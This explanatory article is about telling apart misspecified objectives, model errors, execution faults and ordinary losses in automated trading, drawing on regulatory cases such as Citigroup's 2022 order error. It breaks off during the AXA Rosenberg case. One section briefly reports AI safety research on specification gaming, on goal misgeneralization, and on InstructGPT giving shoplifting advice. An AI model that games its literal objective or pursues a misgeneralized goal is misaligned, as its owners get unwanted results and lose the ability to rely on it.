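# Attributing automated trading losses to misspecified objectives, model errors or execution faults

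## How an automated trading system works and where a loss can arise

An automated trading system is software that makes at least some of the decisions in a trade without a person, such as whether to buy or sell, when, at what price and how much. Banks, funds and specialist trading firms use these systems. Professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator.

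An automated trading system can lose money with or without a fault. A misspecified objective is a goal or instruction that, even when carried out exactly and under true assumptions, gives a result its owner did not want. A model error is a false assumption or forecast about the market on which the system relied. An execution fault is a defect in code, configuration or deployment that makes the system depart from its specification, the written or coded statement of what it should do. An ordinary loss involves no fault and falls within the range expected of a sound strategy. Each calls for a very different response, so a firm may leave a bug running because it blames bad luck, or abandon a working strategy because it mistakes an ordinary loss for a model error.

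Software engineers made much the same distinctions for systems in general. In *The meaning of requirements*, Michael Jackson pointed out that results can be disastrous even when the hardware performs correctly and the software satisfies its specification. He traced such failures to wrongly identified or badly expressed requirements, or to faulty reasoning about the software's environment. In trading, a badly expressed requirement is a misspecified objective, and faulty reasoning about the environment is a model error. Software that does not satisfy its specification has an execution fault.

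### From an aim to a written goal

Every trade starts with something the owner wants. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, later fined the firm £27.8 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the trader's instruction through the firm's systems almost minute by minute.

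The trader had to enter the intended trade on a screen with two fields, one for the dollar value of the basket of shares and one for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth roughly $7,700, so the software built a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

A misspecified objective arises at this step, when what the owner writes down differs from what the owner wants. Under the definitions above, the Citigroup slip is a misspecified objective because the software carried out the instruction it received, although people in the markets would call it a "fat-finger" error and might class it as a technical failure.

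The written goal of a strategy that runs day after day is a standing description or a formula. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that many of the ten firms it covered kept an inventory with a description of each algorithm's objective, "ie its intended behaviour". When a developer tunes a strategy by computer, the goal is often a high Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. A strategy that earns 10% a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. If its returns follow a normal curve and one day's return does not affect the next, it will still have ordinary losses, falling short of the risk-free rate in about one year in six and on nearly half of all trading days. The formula also omits limits that the owner may need, such as avoiding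 a sudden fall of 30% that the owner could not survive.

### The models

An automated trading system uses models to turn its goal into orders. *Algorithmic Trading Review*, a survey from the UK Centre for Financial Computing, describes three that help choose the portfolio. The alpha model forecasts prices, the risk model estimates how much the portfolio could lose, and the transaction cost model estimates what trading will cost. The survey's example is a momentum strategy, which buys a stock when its price is above its average for the last 60 minutes, on the assumption that rising stocks will keep rising. If losses pass a threshold from the risk model, the program sells everything and stops until a person restarts it.

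Model errors can arise at this stage. The assumption about rising stocks may be false, or true only in some years. If the risk model sets the threshold in the wrong place, the system will sell everything when the owner should have held on, or fail to sell when it should have, even though the code runs correctly.

Developers look for such errors with a backtest, a simulation of the strategy on past market data. The survey's example uses six years of daily prices for large US companies. The developer picks the settings with the best results on the first five years, then tests them on the sixth, which played no part in the choice. According to the survey, a backtest cannot predict a strategy's future performance and is mainly useful for exposing weaknesses.

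A backtest also rests on assumptions. The example keeps only companies with prices for the whole period from July 2005 to July 2011, so the simulated market omits firms that collapsed or disappeared in a merger during the financial crisis. This simplification is convenient for teaching, but in a live strategy it would be a model error that could cause losses, since nobody in 2005 could have known which companies to leave out.

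### Parent orders, child orders and fills

Once the system has selected what to hold, it has to trade. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the usual route of an order at an investment firm. The portfolio manager's order goes into an order management system, which checks it against internal rules and regulations, and then to a second system that passes it to a broker's algorithm. The algorithm splits the whole order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders that go to market. Each completed purchase or sale, called a fill, is reported back to the order management system, which updates the record of positions and allocates the shares to individual funds.

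Beason and Wahal had data on 2.3 million parent orders from 961 institutions. The average parent order was for $287,000 over 84 minutes. The parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, or about 130 each.

The reason for all this slicing is market impact, the price change caused by one's own trading. Staff at the US markets regulator, the SEC (2014), noted that institutional orders are typically too large to execute at once without moving the price too far. The size of the effect follows a fairly regular pattern, the square-root law:

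price change ≈ c × σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the parent order, V is the stock's daily trading volume, σ is its daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily price changes), and c is a constant that varies from stock to stock. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tested the law on eight years of records covering every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The exponent averaged 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root, and c averaged 0.842. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same law for Apple shares.

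With the Tokyo average, an order for 1% of the day's volume in a stock whose daily volatility is 2% moves the price by about 0.17%, and an order for 20% of the volume moves it by about 0.75%. These are averages over many orders, and a single order can move the price much more. A strategy with an expected gain of 0.05% per trade can look profitable in a backtest that ignores impact, then lose money once it places large orders. The cause is a model error in the estimate of transaction costs, although the loss appears only when the orders reach the market.

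An execution fault can occur wherever software turns one statement into another, and splitting a parent order into child orders can go wrong in many ways. A slicing routine may get stuck in a loop and keep sending child orders after the parent is complete. If fills fail to reach the record of positions, the system may keep buying shares it already holds. Knight Capital's 2012 loss is the standard example of an execution fault.

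Traders use "execution" to mean carrying out orders. *Algorithmic Trading Review* uses it this way, describing trade execution as the stage that settles how to trade, after which an analyst measures the gap between the price at the time of the decision and the price finally paid or received. A trader who complains of poor execution usually means that this gap was wide, which can happen without an execution fault. Suppose an owner tells the system to sell 20% of a day's volume before noon, and the price drops by 0.75% or more as it does so. The trade was expensive, but there was no execution fault because the system followed its instruction. The owner either gave an instruction that did not serve the aim or relied on a wrong estimate of market impact. It can be hard to tell which, as with the automated sell program that US regulators linked to the "flash crash" of May 2010.

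### Hard limits

Most firms do not trust any of these steps completely, so they place hard limits along the way. A hard limit automatically blocks orders above a set size, price deviation or exposure, whatever caused them. The trader cannot click past it as they could a warning.

Citigroup's order-entry system had two hard limits for any single stock in a basket, $2 billion and 200 million shares. These limits stopped 58 of the 349 orders, and those 58 were worth $248 billion. No hard limit applied to the basket as a whole in London. The firm's New York desk had such a limit, set at $4 billion in 2022, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled the entire basket. A $4 billion cap lets a $58 million basket through and blocks a $444 billion one, without anyone having to know why the basket is so large.

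Where the firm applies the cap matters as much as its level. If the cap is $1 million per child order, an algorithm stuck in a loop could send 500 child orders of $100,000 to fill a $10 million parent order. Each child order would pass the check, but together they would total $50 million. For this reason, ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders.

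After a few more blocks, $189 billion of Citigroup's basket reached an algorithm that spreads an order over the day in line with trading volume. This kept most of the order off the market, and further controls suspended 242 of the stock orders while they were running. The trader noticed the error at 09:07, eleven minutes after sending the basket, when the record of positions showed a growing $800 million bet against European shares. By the time the cancellation went through at 09:10, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, about 3.4% of that amount.

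### Why the loss does not identify its cause

Suppose a fund buys 200,000 shares at $50 and the price falls 4% the next day. The accounts would show the same $10 million position and $400,000 loss in each of the following four cases. The owner may never have wanted more than $5 million in one company, but nobody wrote that limit into the specification. The risk model may have put the stock's daily volatility at 1% when it was really 4%, so the system bought too much. The specification may have called for 100,000 shares, but the software sent the order twice. Or the system may have worked correctly, with volatility at 2% as modelled, and the price fell by two standard deviations, which a normal curve would produce on about six trading days a year.

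Whether the result is a gain or a loss is no better a guide. If the price had risen 4%, the duplicated order would have earned the fund an extra $200,000, and quite possibly nobody would have looked for the bug.

An investigator therefore needs other records: the specification, the code, the forecasts and the order log. People disagree about how much an investigator can learn from them. One view is that tests on these records can separate the possible causes of a loss. This view can draw on *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), in which Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out how requirements, specifications and knowledge of the environment relate. Roughly, if the beliefs about the environment are true and the software meets its specification, the owner should get what the requirement describes. When the owner does not, an investigator can compare the orders with the specification,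 the forecasts with the market, and the specification with the owner's aim. In markets, however, an owner can reasonably require only a range of results, so a bad result within that range does not violate the requirement.

The other view is that most large losses have several causes, so looking for a single one misdescribes them. Citigroup's loss fits this view fairly well. The trader checked the size of the basket on a display that should have shown about $444 billion. The display had lost its price feed and used a default price of −1, so it showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. That is arguably an execution fault. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the warnings that a trader could override. Another control suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved by 15%. The firm had raised that threshold from 5%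 during the turbulence of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. An outdated assumption about how far prices normally move is close to a model error. The desk that usually monitored for problems was on leave, and its stand-ins did not escalate the alerts.

A defender of the tests can answer that only one of these things put the wrong number into the order, and that the others let it through. But the FCA found that a limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident despite the typing error. The two views differ, among other things, on whether a missing safeguard counts as a cause of the loss or only as a failure to stop it.

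## The view that the three causes can be told apart by tests

The case for testing rests on a piece of logic from software engineering. In their 1997 paper, Zave and Jackson listed the conditions that developers should meet before they build a system, and Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the list in full. The developers need a set of requirements, R, which the customer has accepted as expressing everything they want from the project. They need a set of statements about the world, K, which they have checked and believe to be true. And they need a specification, S, from which, together with K, they can prove that the customer will get what the requirements describe:

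K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from K and S.

Jackson used the example of a lift to explain why the proof needs K. The customer wants the car to stop level with a floor, but the software can only switch the motor on or off, set its direction and read sensors in the shaft. The proof therefore also needs facts about the equipment. A sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor.

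Similarly, a trading program can send orders, cancel them and read prices, while its owner cares about money and holdings. Zave later summed up the 1997 paper by writing that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

When the owner gets an unwanted result, at least one part of this argument has failed. If the program does not satisfy S, there is an execution fault. If K is false, there is a model error. If the program satisfies S and K is true, the objective is misspecified, because either R omits something the owner cares about or S does not achieve R. In the lift, a bug might leave the motor running too long, a worn brake might let the car rise 12 inches instead of 8, or the owner might have wanted hospital beds to travel without stopping and never told anyone.

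The strongest point in favour of this view is that every unwanted result must come from at least one of the three failures. An ordinary loss involves none of them, because it falls within the range of results that the owner accepted. Several failures can occur at once, and how to divide the loss between them is a separate dispute.

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to software that learns from data. They treat a failure as evidence of incomplete assumptions, poor requirements or a specification that does not achieve the requirements, and give each its own repair. When they tested an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, it failed to brake properly for some children and in some bad weather. They traced failures in extreme fog to the assumptions, because nobody had properly defined the conditions in which the car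 was supposed to drive.

### Three tests and the records they need

An investigator starts with the order test, checking whether the logged orders match the specification, given the inputs the program received. If they do not, there is an execution fault.

This test can be strict if the specification is precise. Jackson wanted developers to be able to reduce a specification to rules that, when a certain condition holds, either require something to happen within a set time or forbid something from happening. The condition may depend only on the history of events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings. "When the fills add up to the parent order, do not send another child order" is such a rule, and anyone with the log can check it line by line.

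The inputs matter because bad data can reach a program that works correctly. Suppose a price feed shows $5 for a $50 share, and the program buys it because it was specified to buy cheap shares. The program passes the order test, so the investigator then applies the same test to the software that supplied the price.

The order test needs the specification and settings in force at the time, the timestamped inputs, and a log of every order and cancellation. The specification must be separate from the code. If the code is the only statement of what the system should do, the code matches it by definition, and the test cannot reveal a coding mistake. The inventories of algorithms that the FCA found at many firms may help, although a description such as "sells large orders in line with volume" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

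If the orders match, the investigator moves on to the forecast test, which checks whether the market stayed within the range the model predicted. If it did not, there is a model error. This test requires the model's forecasts as they stood before the trade, the data behind them and a record of what the market then did. The forecasts must include a range, because a forecast of exactly 20 cents will almost always be wrong.

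The forecasts must also allow for the system's own trading, so a large seller needs to forecast the price after market impact. Jackson noted that a new system almost always changes its environment, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict, and that the developer needs the facts as they will be after the change. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students based on the 1997 paper, is less careful on this point. It defines a statement of fact about the environment as describing it "without or in spite of the machine", which a large seller could easily take to mean the price as it would be without the sale.

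If the forecasts also hold up, the investigator applies the owner test by asking whether the owner, informed beforehand, would have rejected this result. If so, the objective was misspecified; otherwise, the loss is ordinary. Engineers try to answer a similar question before they release a system, in a process they call validation. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), validation ensures that a specification meets the needs of the user, developer or society.

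The owner test refers to an informed owner because people choose goals using their own beliefs, which may be wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) formalises this for people who give goals to robots. A person will think a goal is good enough if every behaviour they believe it could produce would meet their expectations. An owner who underestimates the cost of a fast sale may therefore ask for one in good faith. The owner test needs a record of what the owner wanted, ideally from before the loss.

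The order of the tests matters because each relies on the results of the earlier ones. An investigator can't fairly judge a forecast for a sale of 1,000,000 shares if the program sold 1,400,000 that day. The owner's reaction to a bug also doesn't show whether the instruction was good. After finding an execution fault, the investigator can still run the other tests, but must first work out what the model would have forecast for the orders the program actually sent.

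### One loss with four causes

Suppose a fund wants to sell 1,000,000 shares when the price is $50. It sells them evenly over one day and ends up $600,000 worse off than if it had sold every share at $50. This could have happened in four ways.

- **Case A:** The model forecasts a market impact of 20 cents a share, and the fund loses $200,000 on the first 1,000,000 shares, as expected. But the program fails to stop and sells another 400,000 shares. The fund buys them back for $1 a share more than it sold them for, which costs another $400,000.
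- **Case B:** The program sells the right number of shares. The model forecasts an impact of 20 cents, but the impact is 60 cents.
- **Case C:** The model forecasts an impact of 60 cents, and the impact is 60 cents. The program had an instruction to sell within the day, but the owner had weeks to sell and wanted a slower, cheaper sale.
- **Case D:** The model forecasts an impact of 20 cents, and the impact is 20 cents. During the day, bad news lowers the average sale price by another 40 cents.

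The tests give a different set of answers in each case. A dash means that an earlier test has already found a fault.

| Case | Do the orders match the specification? | Was the market within the predicted range? | Would the owner have rejected the result beforehand? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | – | – | Execution fault |
| B | Yes | No | – | Model error |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misspecified objective |
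| D | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary loss |

An investigator can identify only case A from the order log alone. In the other three cases, the program could send exactly the same orders and receive the same average price of $49.40. Only the forecast distinguishes case B from case C, so the investigator cannot tell them apart if nobody kept it.

Cases B and D are harder to separate because the forecast is the same in both. Suppose the share's daily volatility is 2%, or $1. If the fund sells evenly over the day, its average sale price will vary with a standard deviation of about 58 cents ($1 divided by √3), even if the impact forecast is perfect. If this variation is normally distributed, a sale with a true impact of 20 cents will cost 60 cents or more about one time in four. That is well within the predicted range, so case B would pass a forecast test based only on the total cost, and its loss would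 look like bad luck.

A defender of the tests can reply that the investigator should check the model's assumptions one at a time. If the model in case B assumed a volume of 18 million shares and only 2 million changed hands, the order was nine times as large relative to volume as the model assumed, and under the square-root law its impact would be three times the forecast. The investigator can find that mistake in the day's market data. In case D, the volume would be as expected, and the price would fall just after an announcement, perhaps along with the prices of similar companies. This check works less well if the model had the right volume but the wrong constant in the square-root formula, because one sale will rarely reveal that error. The investigator will then need statistical tests on many sales.

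Whether there was a fault in Case C depends entirely on what the owner wanted. If the owner had needed the cash that evening, the same orders, forecast and prices would have involved no fault, because the 60 cents would have been the price of a fast sale.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

AI safety researchers use a similar division. In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished between the ideal, design and revealed specifications of an AI system. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates these with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, such as a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and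 penalises it for being slow. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines misspecification as a gap between the ideal and design specifications, which is much like a misspecified objective. One possible result is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner describe a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It earned the most points by circling in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race. The program would pass an order test based on the scoring rule, but its designers would reject the result.

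The DeepMind division is also useful for systems that learn their behaviour. When a programmer writes every rule by hand, a departure from the specification usually means a bug. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a program can go wrong without a bug or a bad scoring rule. They trained a program on a game in which it earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, the program often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although it had never earned points for shields. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a program competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation despite correct feedback in training.

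A trading program trained only on calm markets could likewise keep trading the same way in a crisis. If its specification covers crises, the order test can identify the problem as an execution fault. If the firm specified only a scoring rule for training, the problem looks more like a model error, because the firm assumed that future markets would resemble the training data.

The two divisions do not match on forecasts. In case B, the program did what its designers built it to do, so the gap seems to lie between the ideal and design specifications, as it does in case C. *Alignment of Language Agents* uses "specification" broadly enough to include a system's training environment, so a false simulation of the market would count as misspecification. Jackson also grouped false assumptions with badly expressed wishes, as errors in requirements engineering. A trading firm has good reason to separate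 them, since it needs a better estimate of volume in case B and needs to ask the owner about the deadline in case C.

The DeepMind division also has no clear place for ordinary losses. In case D, the ideal, design and revealed specifications could all agree, and the fund would still lose money. DeepMind's wider scheme includes robustness, which ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* describes as designing a system to withstand perturbations. Bad news during a sale is a perturbation, but even a sound strategy will lose money on some perturbations. To tell whether a loss was ordinary, the investigator still needs to know the range of losses the model predicted.

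Another difficulty is that several goals may fit the same behaviour, as Shah and colleagues point out. They also define a system's goals relative to its environment, so in their account its behaviour doesn't reveal a single objective. They could not settle the cause in one of their examples, in which InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. The model may have learned the wrong goal from good feedback. But the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent.

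### Hindsight about what the owner wanted

The owner test is the weakest of the three because an owner can supply the evidence after the loss. Suppose that in case C nobody recorded the owner's deadline, and after losing $600,000 the owner says a slower sale would have been fine. This may be true, but if the price had fallen by $5 the following week, the fast sale would have saved the fund millions of dollars, and the owner would probably not have complained.

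The owner could do the same in case D by claiming that they would never have sold on a day when news was due. An ordinary loss would then count as a misspecified objective. Extended to every trade, this reasoning would mean that no loss would count as ordinary, since any owner who knew the outcome in advance would reject a losing trade. "Informed beforehand" must therefore mean that the owner knows the possible results and their probabilities, but not which result will occur. In case D, the question is whether the owner would have accepted a sale with an average cost of 20 cents a share and about a one-in-four chance of costing 60 cents or more.

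Even with the right question, the answer may be unreliable. An owner may want to blame whoever wrote the instruction, while the software supplier may want to blame bad luck. Neither has to be lying, since people who know how a sale turned out may misremember how much they cared about speed.

Good engineering practice can add to the problem. Bennaceur and colleagues let developers revise the requirements after a failure to better capture what people need, which makes sense for the next version of a system. But if an investigator judges an old loss by the new requirements, the original objective will look misspecified even if the owner was happy with it at the time.

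Zave and Jackson's conditions would prevent this, because the customer has to accept the requirements before the developers build anything. However, few owners are likely to write down everything they want, so a more practical solution is to write down in advance which outcomes would be unacceptable. Before the sale in case C, the owner might write: "I have three weeks to sell. Do not accept a forecast impact above 30 cents a share without asking me." If the program's instructions omitted this note, the investigator can show that the objective was misspecified without relying on the owner's memory. If the note was part of the specification and the program sold anyway, the loss would be an execution fault.

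The owner must word such a note carefully. If it ruled out any sale that actually cost 60 cents or more, about one in four sound sales would break the rule through bad luck alone. A limit on the forecast cost avoids this, as does a limit on the chance of a large loss, such as "no more than a 1% chance of losing over $2 million". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar rule for AI agents, which would block an action if the chance of violating any plausible interpretation of a safety specification was above a set threshold.

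The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that a written list can solve the problem. A foolproof specification of unacceptable behaviour might have to cover an exponentially large number of cases. Just 20 conditions that can each be true or false produce more than a million combinations, and an owner might object to any of them.

A defender of the tests can answer that the owner should list outcomes instead of behaviours. A limit on forecast cost covers sales that are too fast, too large or in a stock that hardly trades, without describing any of them. But it would not help an owner who objected to selling to a particular rival, and no owner will think of everything. If a loss involves something missing from the list, the investigator still has to ask the owner what they would have wanted, and should treat the answer as weaker evidence than a record made before the loss.

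## The view that most large losses have several causes at once

Each of the four cases of the $600,000 loss had at most one fault, because the example was meant to keep the faults separate. Many people who study accidents think that, in practice, a large loss usually needs several things to go wrong together.

### Normal accidents and systems safety

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known version of this view after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that technologies that combine complex interactions with tight coupling will have accidents whatever their operators do, often without any human error. In complex interactions, parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means each part's output feeds straight into another, leaving people little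 time to step in. Perrow also doubted that extra safety devices help much, since each adds a part that can interact with the rest and may make operators overconfident.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her approach, a system is safe while it stays within certain constraints, which equipment, software, operators and managers all help to enforce. Accidents happen when this enforcement is inadequate, which is possible even if every component works as specified. For example, one constraint might be that a program must never sell more than its parent order. The slicing routine, the check on outgoing orders, the staff who watch the firm's positions and the managers who decide how much testing the code needs should all help enforce it. If the program oversells, all of these safeguards have failed, and a bug in the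 routine explains only one of the failures. The SEC reasoned similarly about Knight Capital, writing that without proper controls a manageable error can become an extreme event.

*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applied Perrow's theory to automated markets. Between September 2017 and December 2020, Min, Borch and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, mostly firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. They also closely studied Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that trades futures with a machine-learning system. Min and Borch interviewed 18 people there, some several times, made three visits and read 324 pages of internal documents, including incident reports.

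They concluded that automated markets have both of Perrow's properties. Trading algorithms respond to the same record of buy and sell orders, the fastest within microseconds. Their main example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US markets lost about $1 trillion in less than half an hour. A large automated sell order helped start the fall, but other things went wrong at the same time. For several stocks, the New York Stock Exchange's data reached the public price feed more than 20 seconds late on average, while its direct feed to trading firms was about 0.008 seconds late. Many firms compare the two feeds to check for bad data, and their systems stopped trading when the feeds disagreed.

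Each firm paused trading as a precaution, but together the pauses took buyers out of a falling market. How much this mattered is unclear. US regulators thought the pauses did not play a dominant role, and later researchers disagreed.

Stop-loss orders can do similar damage. A stop-loss order triggers a sale when the price falls to a set level. The sale pushes the price down further and may trigger another firm's stop-loss order. Other firms cannot see these orders until they trigger, so even a careful forecaster may not account for them.

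The evidence from Tyler Capital is about how a careful firm avoids disaster. In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both transatlantic cables linking the firm to its system in Illinois, although the network provider had laid them far apart for safety. The system could keep trading, but staff in London lost their fast connection for monitoring it. Within 30 minutes, they had tried a slower tool, decided it was not good enough and shut the system down. The following year, the firm hired lawyers to test it with an imaginary catastrophe. To make the scenario disastrous enough, staff had to combine several failures, assume that their usual monitoring was defective and relax some of the system's controls.

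This suggests why large losses might have several causes. If a firm's safeguards catch most single faults, the faults that get through will tend to coincide with a broken or missing safeguard. But Min and Borch did not count how many losses had several causes, so their study cannot establish that most do. Their interviewees also had an interest in making their firms look reliable, although Min and Borch checked what Tyler Capital's staff told them against documents and other interviews. Perrow did not think every financial disaster was a normal accident, and he blamed the 2008 crisis on wrongdoing by financiers.

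### Two faults and a $10 million loss

Suppose a program has a bug that makes it sell too many shares, and its owner has also told it to sell much too fast. The firm loses $10 million. An investigator works out what the loss would have been if one or both faults had been fixed.

| Repair | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| Code only | $4 million |
| Goal only | $3 million |
| Code and goal | $1 million |

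The last $1 million is an ordinary loss. If the investigator blames only the bug, the firm may repair the code, keep the bad goal and lose $4 million the next time. Blaming only the goal could leave the bug in place and expose the firm to a $3 million loss.

Estimating what each fault cost does not show how to divide the loss either. Repairing the code alone would have saved $6 million, and repairing the goal alone would have saved $7 million. If the firm claimed $6 million from its software supplier and $7 million from whoever set the goal, it would collect $13 million for a $10 million loss.

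The investigator could instead make the repairs one after the other, so that the savings add up to $9 million, but the split between code and goal then depends on the order. If the investigator repairs the code first, the code accounts for $6 million and the goal for $3 million, since the second repair reduces the loss from $4 million to $1 million. Repairing the goal first changes the split to $7 million for the goal and $2 million for the code.

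The amounts change because the two faults make each other worse. With a good goal, the bug adds $2 million to the ordinary loss. With good code, the bad goal adds $3 million. Together they add $9 million, because the program is selling the extra shares at the worst possible speed. Neither fault alone causes the additional $4 million, but an investigator who repairs them one at a time attributes all of it to whichever fault is repaired first.

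In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the players in a game. Applied to losses, it averages what each repair saves over every possible order:

code = ½ × [(10 − 4) + (3 − 1)] = $4 million

goal = ½ × [(10 − 3) + (4 − 1)] = $5 million

This splits the additional $4 million equally. The two shares add up to the $9 million that the repairs would save, and the order no longer matters.

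But the equal weighting is a convention, and someone could argue that the goal should come first because the owner set it before anyone wrote the code. The Shapley shares are also a poor guide to what to repair. If the firm can afford only one repair, it needs to know that fixing the code saves $6 million and fixing the goal saves $7 million. The shares of $4 million and $5 million don't match the savings from any single repair in the table.

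### Replaying losses in a simulated payment system

All of these calculations require knowing what would have happened after each repair. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, studied a simulation in which this can be known. A program handles customers' orders and must decide whether to ship the goods before a deadline. It learns about payments from four systems, including a payment processor and a bank feed, but some messages to those systems arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. The simulation has no other source of chance, so Sharma could repair one message, run the same episode again and be sure that any change in the loss came from the repair.

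Sharma splits each loss into three parts:

L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)] + [L(π, w₀) − L(π\*, w₀)] + L(π\*, w₀)

L is the loss, π is the set of rules the program follows, and π\* is the best set of rules that uses no privileged information. The symbol w stands for the world with its faulty messages, and w₀ stands for the same world with every message repaired. The first bracket is therefore the effect of the faulty messages, the second is the effect of using worse rules than necessary, and the last term is the loss that remains with repaired messages and the best rules.

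Sharma calls this split exact because the three parts always add up to the loss. But the split assumes that the messages are repaired before the rules. In the $10 million example, with the code in place of the messages and the goal in place of the rules, the formula gives $6 million, $3 million and $1 million. Repairing the rules first would give a different but equally exact split. Sharma uses Shapley's method only afterwards, to divide the effect of the faulty messages among individual messages.

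Sharma tested which methods could identify a known cause by planting causes in 545 episodes and adding harmless faults as distractions. The table shows how often each method identified a true cause.

| Planted cause | Episodes | Changing only the program's decisions | Repairing one message at a time | Smallest sufficient repair, or Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty message | 169 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
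| Two messages, harmful only together | 126 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two messages, each enough alone | 70 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The program's own rules | 180 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Repairing one message at a time doesn't reveal the causes when either of two faulty messages is enough to cause the loss. The loss still occurs whichever one the investigator repairs, so both look harmless.

Sharma also measured how often such interactions arose when nobody had planted them. In 27.8% of the 320 episodes in which faulty messages caused a loss, the savings from single repairs did not add up to the savings from repairing everything. In 5.6%, no single repair saved anything. These rates depend on how the simulation generates faults, so they are weak evidence of how often real losses have interacting causes.

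Shapley's method took an average of 280.1 replays per episode because it needs the loss under many combinations of repairs. Eight faults have 256 possible combinations, and each extra fault doubles the number. Searching for the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss took an average of 2.3 replays, because the search tries single repairs first and never needed more than two repairs. A firm can use this search to decide what to repair, but not how to divide the cost of the loss.

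The method that could change only the program's decisions did worst. It attributed to the program $114,383.40 of losses that faulty messages had caused, and following its findings would have recovered none of the money. This was inevitable because the method tests whether a different decision would have reduced the loss, so it can identify only decisions as causes.

In one episode, the program lost $28 because a message confirming a customer's payment never arrived and another message arrived out of order. Repairing either message would have prevented the loss, so Shapley's method attributed $14 to each. The decision-only method attributed the full $28 to the program's not shipping the goods at the start, when it had no evidence that the customer had paid.

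Sharma used this method as a simplified stand-in for published tools that assign blame in the runs of language-model agents, and did not test the tools themselves. Human reviewers can make the same mistake. If those who reviewed Citigroup's $444 billion basket had considered only what the trader could have done differently, they would have found the trader at fault and missed the display with the broken price feed.

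*CausalLoss-Fin* is a preprint by a single author, and its programs follow fixed rules rather than using a language model. It also studies payments, not trading. A faulty message in its simulation can do harm only by misleading the program, whereas a trading bug can lose money directly. Other traders would also have responded differently to different orders, so an investigator replaying a trading loss needs a model of their responses, and that model may be wrong.

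### AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma

Two SEC cases show how hard it can be to assign a real loss to a single category. AXA Rosenberg managed shares for institutions with an alpha model, a risk model and an Optimizer, which used both models to recommend a portfolio. Pittman (2017), in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, describes the SEC's findings in *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). In 2007, two programmers connecting a new risk model to the Optimizer confused percentages with decimals, so some risks apparently counted for only a hundredth of what they should have. The simulations the firm ran before introducing the new version did not reveal the mistake, and nobody independent had checked the code.

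An employee found the error in June 2009. According to the SEC, the firm's co-founder and chairman, Barr Rosenberg, decided to wait for a planned update before correcting it and told staff not to inform clients. The firm finished correcting the error that November and told its clients about it the following year. Rosenberg later accepted a lifetime ban from the industry, and the firm agreed to pay $217 million to harmed clients and a $25 million penalty. Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

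Under the definitions above, this was an execution fault, because the code did not weight the risks as specified. But the code was part of the model, and the mistake in it led the firm to misjudge risk. Someone who saw only the recommended portfolios would have taken it for a model error.

The bug was also active during the financial crisis, when many similar funds without it did badly. Those funds' models favoured bank shares that looked cheap by historical standards, and some of those shares soon became almost worthless. A client who lost money with AXA Rosenberg may therefore have suffered from a coding error, a false assumption about cheap shares, a market crash, and then the firm's failure to fix the bug for several months after learning of it.

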